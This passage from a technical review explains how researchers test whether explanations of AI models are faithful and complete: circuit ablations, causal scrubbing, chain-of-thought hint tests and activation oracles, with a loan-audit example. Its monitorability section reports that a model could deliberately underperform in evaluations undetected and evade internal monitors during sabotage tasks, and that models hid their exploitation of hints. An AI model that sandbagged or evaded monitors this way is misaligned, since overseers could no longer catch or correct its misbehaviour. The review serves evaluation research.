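These choices greatly affected the results. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the circuit's score substantially. Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Ablating at every word position also lowered it, while averaging over a larger reference set raised it. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its connections and word positions. The version of the test that matched this definition had a median score well over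 100%, meaning that the circuit usually gave the right name a larger advantage than the whole model did.

The order of the arithmetic also affected the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores. In an invented example with two sentences, the model's logit differences are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%.

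The average also hid large errors on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found sentences on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, and others on which it preferred the wrong name. A circuit can match the model on average because its errors cancel out. This matters in lending, where each refusal needs its own reasons. An auditor should therefore ask for the spread of scores and the worst cases as well as the mean. The researchers found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits, one for completing Python documentation and one for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

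Knowing how a model works does not always settle which ablation is right. Miller and colleagues tested this with tiny transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that a compiler had built from written programs. One of these models calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces the position with an identical one and changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant, whereas zero ablation destroys the position and makes the connection seem essential.

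An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and tested three automatic discovery methods that used resampling. None fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match resampling and made all three methods work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The "correct" circuit depends on whether the person asking counts working out the position as part of the task.

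The field did not settle on one procedure afterwards. In 2026, Rai and colleagues and Cho and colleagues both ablated components by substituting activity from counterfactual prompts, which is one reasonable choice among several. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues still found no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit such experiments in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026). They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right and that differences in method had made their results incomparable. For patching, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues suggest using several sets of prompts and reporting how much the outcome varies.

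### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check whether a circuit contains the right parts, but an explanation usually also describes what each part does. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a way to test the whole description at once. The researcher draws the explanation as a diagram of calculations and matches each calculation to a component of the model. The explanation implies that certain pieces of the model's activity are interchangeable, and the method swaps them wherever it can.

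Suppose the bank claims that component A checks whether an applicant has missed more than three payments, component B checks whether the card balance is over the limit, the model refuses if either is true, and component C doesn't matter. For each application, the test would then:

1. Replace A's activity with its activity for a random applicant who gives the same answer about missed payments.
2. Replace B's activity with its activity for another random applicant who gives the same answer about card balance.
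3. Replace C's activity with its activity for any applicant at all.
4. Apply the same rule further back, so that the parts of the application that A supposedly ignores come from a random applicant too.
5. Compare the model's average performance with its performance before the swaps.

If A also responds to postcode and the model uses that information, the swaps scramble it and performance falls. An ordinary circuit test would miss this problem, because A belongs in the circuit whether or not it responds to postcode.

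Redwood Research argue for resampling because they treat "this component doesn't matter" as a claim about information. The model may well need the component's activity to stay within its usual range, even if it makes no difference which input that activity comes from. Zero and mean ablation stop the activity from varying as usual, so they test the claim on a slightly different model.

The method revealed gaps in explanations that had seemed good. Redwood Research applied it to a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, measuring how much of the model's performance each explanation preserved. On their scale, 100% is the model's normal loss (a measure of error) and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled. A less detailed explanation scored 88% and a more detailed one 72%. Redwood also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier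 in the text. That account recovered only 35% of performance, and several refinements raised this to 86%.

An explanation can score high and still be false. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together, and neither could the test on data in which every doctor was male. The method only allows swaps between inputs that match exactly, and sometimes the data contain no match. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out parts of the model that work against the behaviour. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whichever details change the explanation's score most.

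Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. In a later comment, one of its co-authors blamed the effort it took, the field's limited interest in checking faithfulness, and the method's tendency to make explanations look bad, which he thought they deserved. He had come to doubt that faithful explanations of realistic models were feasible, and preferred to judge techniques by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another participant replied that researchers had used causal scrubbing on toy models with reasonable success. Someone involved in the research also commented that they regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the numbers.

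### Models built for smaller circuits

If explanations of ordinary models fail strict tests, researchers can instead train models that are easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights (connection strengths) to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance with everything else mean-ablated.

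The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar training loss. One circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Another circuit counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

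Gao and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that their circuits fall short of full causal scrubbing. Under that test, activity that is equivalent according to the explanation should be interchangeable, which held for only some of their tasks. Parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation should also be replaceable with any value they took during training, and early results suggested that this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The researchers also rescaled and shifted each pruned circuit's final outputs to improve its predictions, but were unsure whether this was justified in general. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so the approach is not a practical way to build or fully explain a frontier model.

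Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation, which Redwood Research argues against. They argue that an unnatural average should usually make a circuit look worse, so it is unlikely to make one look better than it is. They also point out that patching can miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a string or a set. Each pair of prompts used the same variable name, so swapping activity within the pair left the name in place and did not test the part of the circuit that copies it. They found good scores much easier to get with patching than with mean ablation, whereas Miller and colleagues had found lower scores with resampling.

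The choice of reference inputs probably explains much of this difference. Miller and colleagues drew both their averages and their replacement activity from sentences with unrelated names. Gao and colleagues compared closely matched pairs with an average over all the training data, and that average removes far more. An auditor therefore needs to know which inputs supplied the replacement activity, as well as whether the test was "mean" or "resample".

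### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave performance unchanged, while an interchange intervention makes a swap that should change the output in a particular way. In the bank's explanation, component A stands for "missed more than three payments". To test this, a researcher could run the model on an applicant with no missed payments and a low balance, but replace A's activity with its activity for someone who has missed five. If the explanation is right, the model will now refuse the first applicant.

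Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such predictions that come true:

Accuracy = (swaps after which the model gives the output that the explanation predicts) / (all swaps tested)

The swaps need careful selection because those that shouldn't change the outcome can inflate the score. Suppose that in 85 of 100 pairs, both applicants give the same answer about missed payments, so the explanation predicts no change. A component that the model never uses could score 0.85 if the explanation already matched the model's ordinary decisions. The auditor should look separately at the 15 swaps where the explanation predicts a change.

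This test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal description correctly summarises a more detailed system. Geiger (2025) uses it as a common language for patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and SAEs, which makes the claims that these methods support easier to compare. Researchers still have to supply the explanation themselves. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that they also have to choose which matches between its variables and the model's components to test, and can miss real structure by choosing badly. Lan and colleagues, citing recent theoretical work, mention the opposite risk, that a very flexible way of matching them will make almost any explanation fit.

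### Scores for features

An SAE's rewritten version of a model's activity is never exact. The usual check puts the SAE's version in place of the original activity and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word. Researchers express the result as the loss recovered:

Loss recovered = (loss with the activity ablated − loss with the SAE's version) / (loss with the activity ablated − loss of the intact model)

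This measure has the same structure as circuit faithfulness and the same weakness. A more destructive ablation raises the SAE's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model's loss is 3.0 and that it rises to 3.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activity. If zeroing the activity raises the loss to 8.0, the SAE recovers 4.8 / 5.0, or 96%. If mean ablation raises the loss only to 5.0, the same SAE recovers 1.8 / 2.0, or 90%.

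The score also doesn't depend on the labels people give the features, so an SAE could recover all the loss even if every label were wrong. Because the loss is averaged over a large body of text, the SAE could drop address information in the few cases that depend on it without changing the score much. If the bank cites 96% as evidence that its list of features is complete, the auditor should ask about the loss on applications where location could matter.

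In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a network of features similar to an SAE's. The graph contains nodes for the input words, the active features and the possible outputs. It also contains error nodes, which stand for the activity that the features fail to reproduce. Including the error nodes keeps the graph's output equal to the model's, so comparing outputs would reveal nothing about how much the features explain. Two other scores measure this instead:

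Replacement score = the share of influence on the output that runs all the way back to the input words, rather than to an error node

Completeness score = the share of each node's direct input that comes from words or features rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more

A small invented graph shows how the replacement and completeness scores differ. The output receives 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature receives 75% of its input from the words and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words, which is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score averages the non-error share of each node's input, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, which gives (1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 0.78. Neither score is comparable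 with completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense, which concerns how a circuit behaves after knockouts, or with the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns whether attribution scores add up to the change in the model's output.

Both scores measure how much of the graph runs through features, which doesn't fully establish that the original model works that way. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits of this kind may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions. They add that attribution graphs do not fully explain attention patterns, which determine where in the text the model takes information from. A graph could therefore score well without explaining why the model attended to an address.

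### Which examples the circuit came from

Researchers find a circuit by running the model on a set of examples and averaging each connection's importance across them. Rai and colleagues showed in 2026 that this method can merge unrelated mechanisms without lowering the faithfulness score. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, on addition and on remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently.

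They then searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition and boxes. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the specialised addition circuit, and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found on boxes alone. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily have taken it for a single mechanism.

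The same thing can happen within what people consider one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of item involved. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of versions to see whether a circuit found on one version worked on the other:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits worked on the other version | 43 |
| Only one did | 86 |
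| Neither did | 7 |

Changing an object's position in the prompt could be enough to make a circuit fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's questions are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms, since a one-way failure could mean that one mechanism contains the other.

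Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. In all seven pairs, this put the two versions in largely separate groups, but the resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in only four. For the other three pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Grouping can therefore suggest that a circuit combines several mechanisms, but cannot yet reliably rule this out.

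The bank's circuit has the same limitation. If the bank found it using mostly urban applicants who had missed payments, a high score would be little evidence about how the model treats rural applicants with clean records, because the model might refuse them through a different circuit. The auditor could test the circuit separately on each group, including groups the bank did not use to find it.

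## How is faithfulness measured when an explanation is written in words?

Few loan officers can read a circuit, so the bank may give the auditor a written explanation instead. If a language model screens the applications, the explanation could be its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, or labels that another model has written for the first model's internal features.

### The hint test

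The usual test of a chain of thought plants a cue and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

Hint score = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue) / (all switched answers)

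The auditor could use postcode as the cue. Suppose changing the postcode turns 100 approvals into refusals, and the reasoning mentions location in 30 of those refusals. The score is 30%, and the other 70 explanations leave out something that changed the decision. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so the auditor should rerun the unaltered applications to see how many decisions flip by chance.

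Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), putting six types of hint into questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard exams for language models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning was not a sign of honesty. Further training that rewarded only final answers made models mention hints modestly more often, but the improvement levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

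Young then ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the score better than size did. A keyword search found hints mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A good score for the reasoning doesn't help applicants if the bank shows them only the final answer.

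How often a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

### Deciding what counts as a mention

Someone, or more often another language model, has to decide whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Researchers have published very different scores for DeepSeek-R1:

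| Test | DeepSeek-R1's score |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with a keyword search and a panel of three models | 94.8% |

The first two tests and Young's all used different set-ups, so some of the variation may be real. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training scored only 7%. The last two rows, however, come from the same answers.

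*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 answers that models switched after seeing a hint. The overall faithfulness score was 74.4% with keywords alone, 82.6% with keywords plus the panel, and 69.7% with Claude. The keyword search looked for any mention of the hint, while Claude judged whether the model treated it as a reason. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the score was 97.3% with the panel version and 53.9% with Claude. In 883 of these cases, only the panel version counted the reasoning as faithful, and in two cases only Claude did. Model rankings also differed, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B first under one of these two classifiers and seventh under the other.

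The auditor would face the same choice. The explanation "The applicant lives in Eastfield. She has missed three payments, so refuse" mentions location but doesn't give it as a reason. The bank could count this as a pass, while the auditor could count it as a failure.

### Cues in documents

A loan-screening model would probably get the address from a credit file or bank statement rather than from the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how much the source of such information matters on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models cues about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. Some cues appeared in the user's message and others in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. Some stated the preference outright, and others implied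 it through raw material such as browsing history.

Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They then combined two rates:

Unverbalised adoption = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision)

If a model follows the cue in half its answers and states its decision to do so in 40% of those, the rate of unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. This rate is useful to an auditor because it also reflects how often the cue affects answers, and rarely mentioning a cue is less worrying in a model that rarely follows one.

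All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came in a tool result rather than a user message, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. A second judge model gave higher scores throughout but reproduced the main findings. A bank that tests its model only with cues in the question could therefore overestimate how often the reasoning reveals what the model took from an applicant's file.

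### Truncating or corrupting the reasoning

Another group of tests checks whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to alter that reasoning.

| Test | Change to the reasoning | Expected result if the model relies on it |
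|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off before the answer | The answer changes |
| Added mistake | Insert an error in one step and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with meaningless symbols such as dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |

For the first three, the score is the fall in the model's support for its original answer:

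Score = support with the original reasoning − support with the altered reasoning

Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 after its own reasoning. If the probability is still 0.85 when dots replace the reasoning, the score is 0.05 and the text made little difference. If it drops to 0.30, the score is 0.60.

A low score doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false, because the model may be able to reject a hopeless application for those same reasons without writing anything. The stated reasoning may also be incomplete even when the score is high.

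A related test alters the model instead of the text. Researchers train the model to forget the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, then check whether its answer changes. Sun and colleagues score the share of steps for which it does. This provides evidence about the model's internal knowledge, but it can only test steps that the model wrote down, so it cannot show whether postcode affected the answer if the reasoning never mentions it.

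### Predicting the model's other answers

A good explanation of one decision should help a reader predict others. Counterfactual simulatability measures this. A reader sees the explanation, predicts what the model will do in a changed version of the case, and compares the prediction with the model's actual answer:

Simulatability = (changed cases the reader predicts correctly) / (changed cases for which the explanation supports a prediction)

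If an explanation attributes a bank model's refusal to three missed payments, the reader should expect an approval if those payments are changed to on time, and no change if only the postcode is changed. A different result in either case counts against the explanation. The test also needs a comparison group that sees no explanation. If that group predicts 80% of the model's answers correctly and readers with the explanation predict 85%, the explanation has improved accuracy by only five percentage points.

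*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a similar check for chains of thought. The tester changes the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning and sees whether the model behaves as the reasoning implies. This catches false reasons more easily than missing ones, because the tester takes the factors to change from the explanation. To test an omitted factor, such as postcode, the tester would have to add it separately.

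Contradictions can also reveal unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions, with different arguments each time. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether applicant A is riskier than B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is riskier than A. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and something other than the stated arguments may be driving the answers. The paper found that models trained to reason were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

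### Whether the measures agree

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied two of the other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. At least 80% of cases had failed the hint test for every combination of model, dataset and hint. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed cases passed the filler-token test, and up to 60% did for one small Llama model. For the same model, at least half of the cases that could be evaluated passed the forgetting test. Google's Gemma did better on filler tokens and worse on forgetting, so these two tests also disagreed with each other.

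Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large network, and leaving out one influence doesn't make the rest false. To test this, they sampled the reasoning many times and measured how often at least one attempt mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, at least one of Gemma's 16 attempts mentioned it in close to 90% of cases. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.

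Their distinction is sound, but it helps the bank less than it might seem to. If each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The auditor reads only one explanation of each applicant's decision, so an incomplete explanation can still mislead.

Sun and colleagues checked agreement differently, by training three small models to do better on one measure and seeing whether the others improved. Training on one of the four text-altering measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If the measures were unrelated, this would happen about half the time. Training on the forgetting test improved the other measures more reliably, in 47 of 55 cases. Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend so much on how the tester identifies a mention of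 the hint.

The choice of intervention seems to matter more than how its effects are scored. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored each of its interventions in three ways and found correlations of at least 0.67 between the scores. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared several new measures on two models that differed in how readily they mentioned hints. All of the measures distinguished the models, but one ranked them in the wrong order. The study validated its measures against the hint test, so anyone who accepts Zaman and Srivastava's criticism has less reason to trust that validation.

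### Monitorability

Monitorability is the narrower question of whether someone reading the reasoning could catch a particular behaviour. Reasoning can leave out much of what happened and still be monitorable. If the bank's model writes "this district has too many defaults" whenever it relies on location, a reviewer can catch its use of location even if the rest of the explanation is wrong. But an accurate account in shorthand that nobody can follow would be faithful and still hard to monitor.

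In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divided monitorability into legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). They had a language model rate both, and checked its ratings on reasoning they had deliberately damaged. Several leading models scored highly. The researchers present the method as a measure of normal behaviour that should accompany tests on models trying to avoid detection.

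Gema and colleagues asked more directly whether seeing the reasoning helped a monitor detect that an answer had followed a user's preference. The reasoning detectably helped GPT-5.6-Luna, the stronger of the two monitors, only when the cue was in the user's message, and not when it came through a tool.

OpenAI defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The company tests what information a monitor needs to catch the model in various scenarios. In non-adversarial tests, OpenAI doesn't interfere with the signals that the model gives the monitor. In adversarial tests, it gives the model a reason to evade monitoring.

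On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Under adversarial conditions, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid coded reasoning in ordinary text. The system card calls the overall decline in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

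OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. Both findings can be true, and an auditor needs to consider them together. In an invented example, if an older model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 tasks and monitors catch 90% of these cases, two go undetected. If a newer model misbehaves in only ten of the tasks but monitors catch 70% of these cases, three go undetected. Part of OpenAI's evidence is that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the system that raised those flags relies on reading the models' reasoning, lower monitorability could explain some of the decrease. In an update on 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advised readers to interpret the alignment results alongside the limitations of its monitoring.

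Fortune (2026) reported concern among safety experts about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing a word and so can do more computation that doesn't appear in the text. The experts worried most that other companies would take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would have to set a minimum level of monitorability, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, left open how much would be enough for safety in a given setting.

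### Labels for internal features

Labels describe parts of the model instead of its reasoning, so they need different tests. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored the labels by simulation, a method that also works for SAE features:

1. Show a language model the label and some text, but not the neuron's activity.
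2. Have it predict how active the neuron will be on each word.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron's activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fitted each label, and they separately searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron. This gave them two error measures:

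Precision = share of the inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron

Recall = share of the inputs activating the neuron that fit the label

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also responded to "Philadelphia". The simulation scores did not help identify the better labels, since their correlation with Huang and colleagues' combined error measure was −0.1.

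The high scores came from the choice of text. Bills and colleagues had scored each label on ten examples, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label correctly predicts the five strong examples, and a random example rarely contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the five random examples have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. On the phrase "in 2000 the", the label predicts activity only on the middle word, so the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 1. Adding "in 2001 the" to the test lowers it to about 0.63.

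Huang and colleagues then used interchange interventions to test whether the model used these neurons as their labels implied. In one type of task, the model completes sentences such as "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons represents the year, giving them the activity they have for 2000 should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words did much better, so the model did contain neurons that mattered, but selecting by label had missed them.

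These results concern single neurons in an old model, and features from a modern SAE may be easier to label. The sampling problem would still affect any label scored mainly on the strongest examples, and ordinary language would still be vague. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", and a feature labelled "related to location" could represent street names, house prices or one district.

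### Models that describe another model's activity

Labelling features one at a time is slow, so researchers have trained language models to answer questions about a model's internal activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built one of the best-known versions in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. A user inserts the original model's activity into the oracle's prompt, in place of words, and asks a question such as "Does the model associate this applicant with a particular district?" The oracle replies in ordinary sentences.

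Another system, the predictive concept decoder, must base its answer on at most 16 active concepts. Barez explains in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that this lets a user trace an answer back to the concepts behind it, which an activation oracle doesn't offer.

Researchers mostly check these systems on questions with known answers, including questions about models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on such auditing tasks. A correct answer can still be misleading, because internal activity often contains enough information to reconstruct the input text. An oracle could recover the applicant's address from the activity and infer the district, even if the model under study never made that connection. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026)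 identifies this problem, text inversion, as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Researchers can check for it by giving an ordinary language model the original text and the same question. If that model answers equally well, the oracle's success is little evidence that it read anything beyond the text.

Bauer and colleagues also found that existing oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. They changed the training data and supplied activity from more layers, which made the oracles much more convenient to use but only slightly more capable. They also released AObench, a set of tests for comparing oracles.

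An oracle's stated confidence does not reliably indicate when it is wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's written confidence did not reflect the signs of uncertainty in its internal activity. The paper also describes reducing hallucinations by sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This removes unstable answers, but it would keep a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

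An oracle's failure to mention a concept, like a probe's failure to detect one, is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activity from the oracle's ability to describe it, and reports that further training can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts.

Barez objects that these systems equate interpretability with predicting the right answer. He would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert spot a mistake and whether a correction based on it works. His proposal is an untested research agenda, but the auditor could apply part of it now. If the oracle's explanation is that the model associates a district with risk, the auditor could alter the activity that supposedly represents the district and see whether the decision changes.

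## Why has no measure of faithfulness or completeness been accepted?

The bank could now give the auditor separate scores for its ranking of inputs, its circuit and its model's written reasoning. Nobody has agreed how high any of these scores should be, or whether they measure the right thing. Better testing practice could remove some of the obstacles to agreement, but not all of them.

### What "complete" means

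People use "completeness" for at least four different properties. In the earlier example, either the applicant's postcode (x1) or nearest branch (x2) can raise the risk flag to 1 by itself. This example helps show how an explanation could have any one of these properties and still mislead the auditor.

| What is "complete" | What it means | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Input scores | The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline | Scores of (0, 1) add up correctly but give postcode no credit |
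| A circuit | The circuit and the model still match after the tester removes the same parts from both | The circuit contains the right parts, but the bank describes them wrongly |
| An attribution graph | Little of each node's input comes from error nodes | The graph covers one application and may not apply to others |
| An explanation under ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability | It covers what its audience needs | A notice tells the applicant what to change but omits what the auditor wants to know |

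An explanation can also be complete in one sense and incomplete in another. If the bank names only the branch, its scores of (0, 1) add up to the right total, and a circuit containing only the branch's route to the flag gives the right output for this applicant. But the circuit is incomplete, because the model can still raise the flag through the postcode.

Giving each property its own name would clear up much of this confusion, so part of the problem is how people use the terms. Someone would still have to decide which property an audit requires, which depends on the audit's purpose.

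Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers cannot rely on agreement coming by itself, even though deep learning produced working methods before it had much theory. They point out that progress in deep learning was clear because models' predictions measurably improved, while explainability has no equivalent sign of progress. Their survey supports this. Respondents most often evaluated explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge (44.1%), which measures plausibility, and only 35.3% used quantitative metrics.

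### Isolating a circuit changes its behaviour

When a tester overwrites everything outside a circuit, the parts inside receive unusual inputs and may respond differently than they would in the intact model. A circuit could then score well because it copes with the replacement activity, even if it poorly matches what the model normally does. Miller and colleagues had already found that the replacement affects a circuit's score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether it can also make a tester choose the wrong circuit.

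They compared circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit might do better simply by keeping more of the model. Each circuit received two scores:

F = −(average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's)

Q = share of answers on new prompts that match the intact model's answers

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. A higher F therefore means a closer match. F is the faithfulness score, which the researchers calculated on 100 prompts. They calculated Q on another 100, always replacing the activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts. (For a task about comparing years, Q was the share of answers that were correct.) If B is the better circuit by Q and W the worse, the score misranks the pair when

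Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Suppose the bank has two circuits with 50 connections each. On new applications, the first matches the model's decision 97% of the time and the second 92%. If the second has the higher faithfulness score, the bank will submit the worse one.

Geng and colleagues first tested the score without using any method to search for circuits. They started from published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, including Wang and colleagues' name task, and from ten models built around known mechanisms. They then swapped between one component and 75% of each circuit for components outside it. With replacement activity taken from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the other ten models. Using zeros instead raised the rate on the year-comparison task from 4.4% to 53.4%.

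They then ran four automatic discovery methods on the same tasks and compared the circuits that each method found. These are the results for the four language-model tasks, again with activity from other prompts:

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q among misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 percentage points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 |

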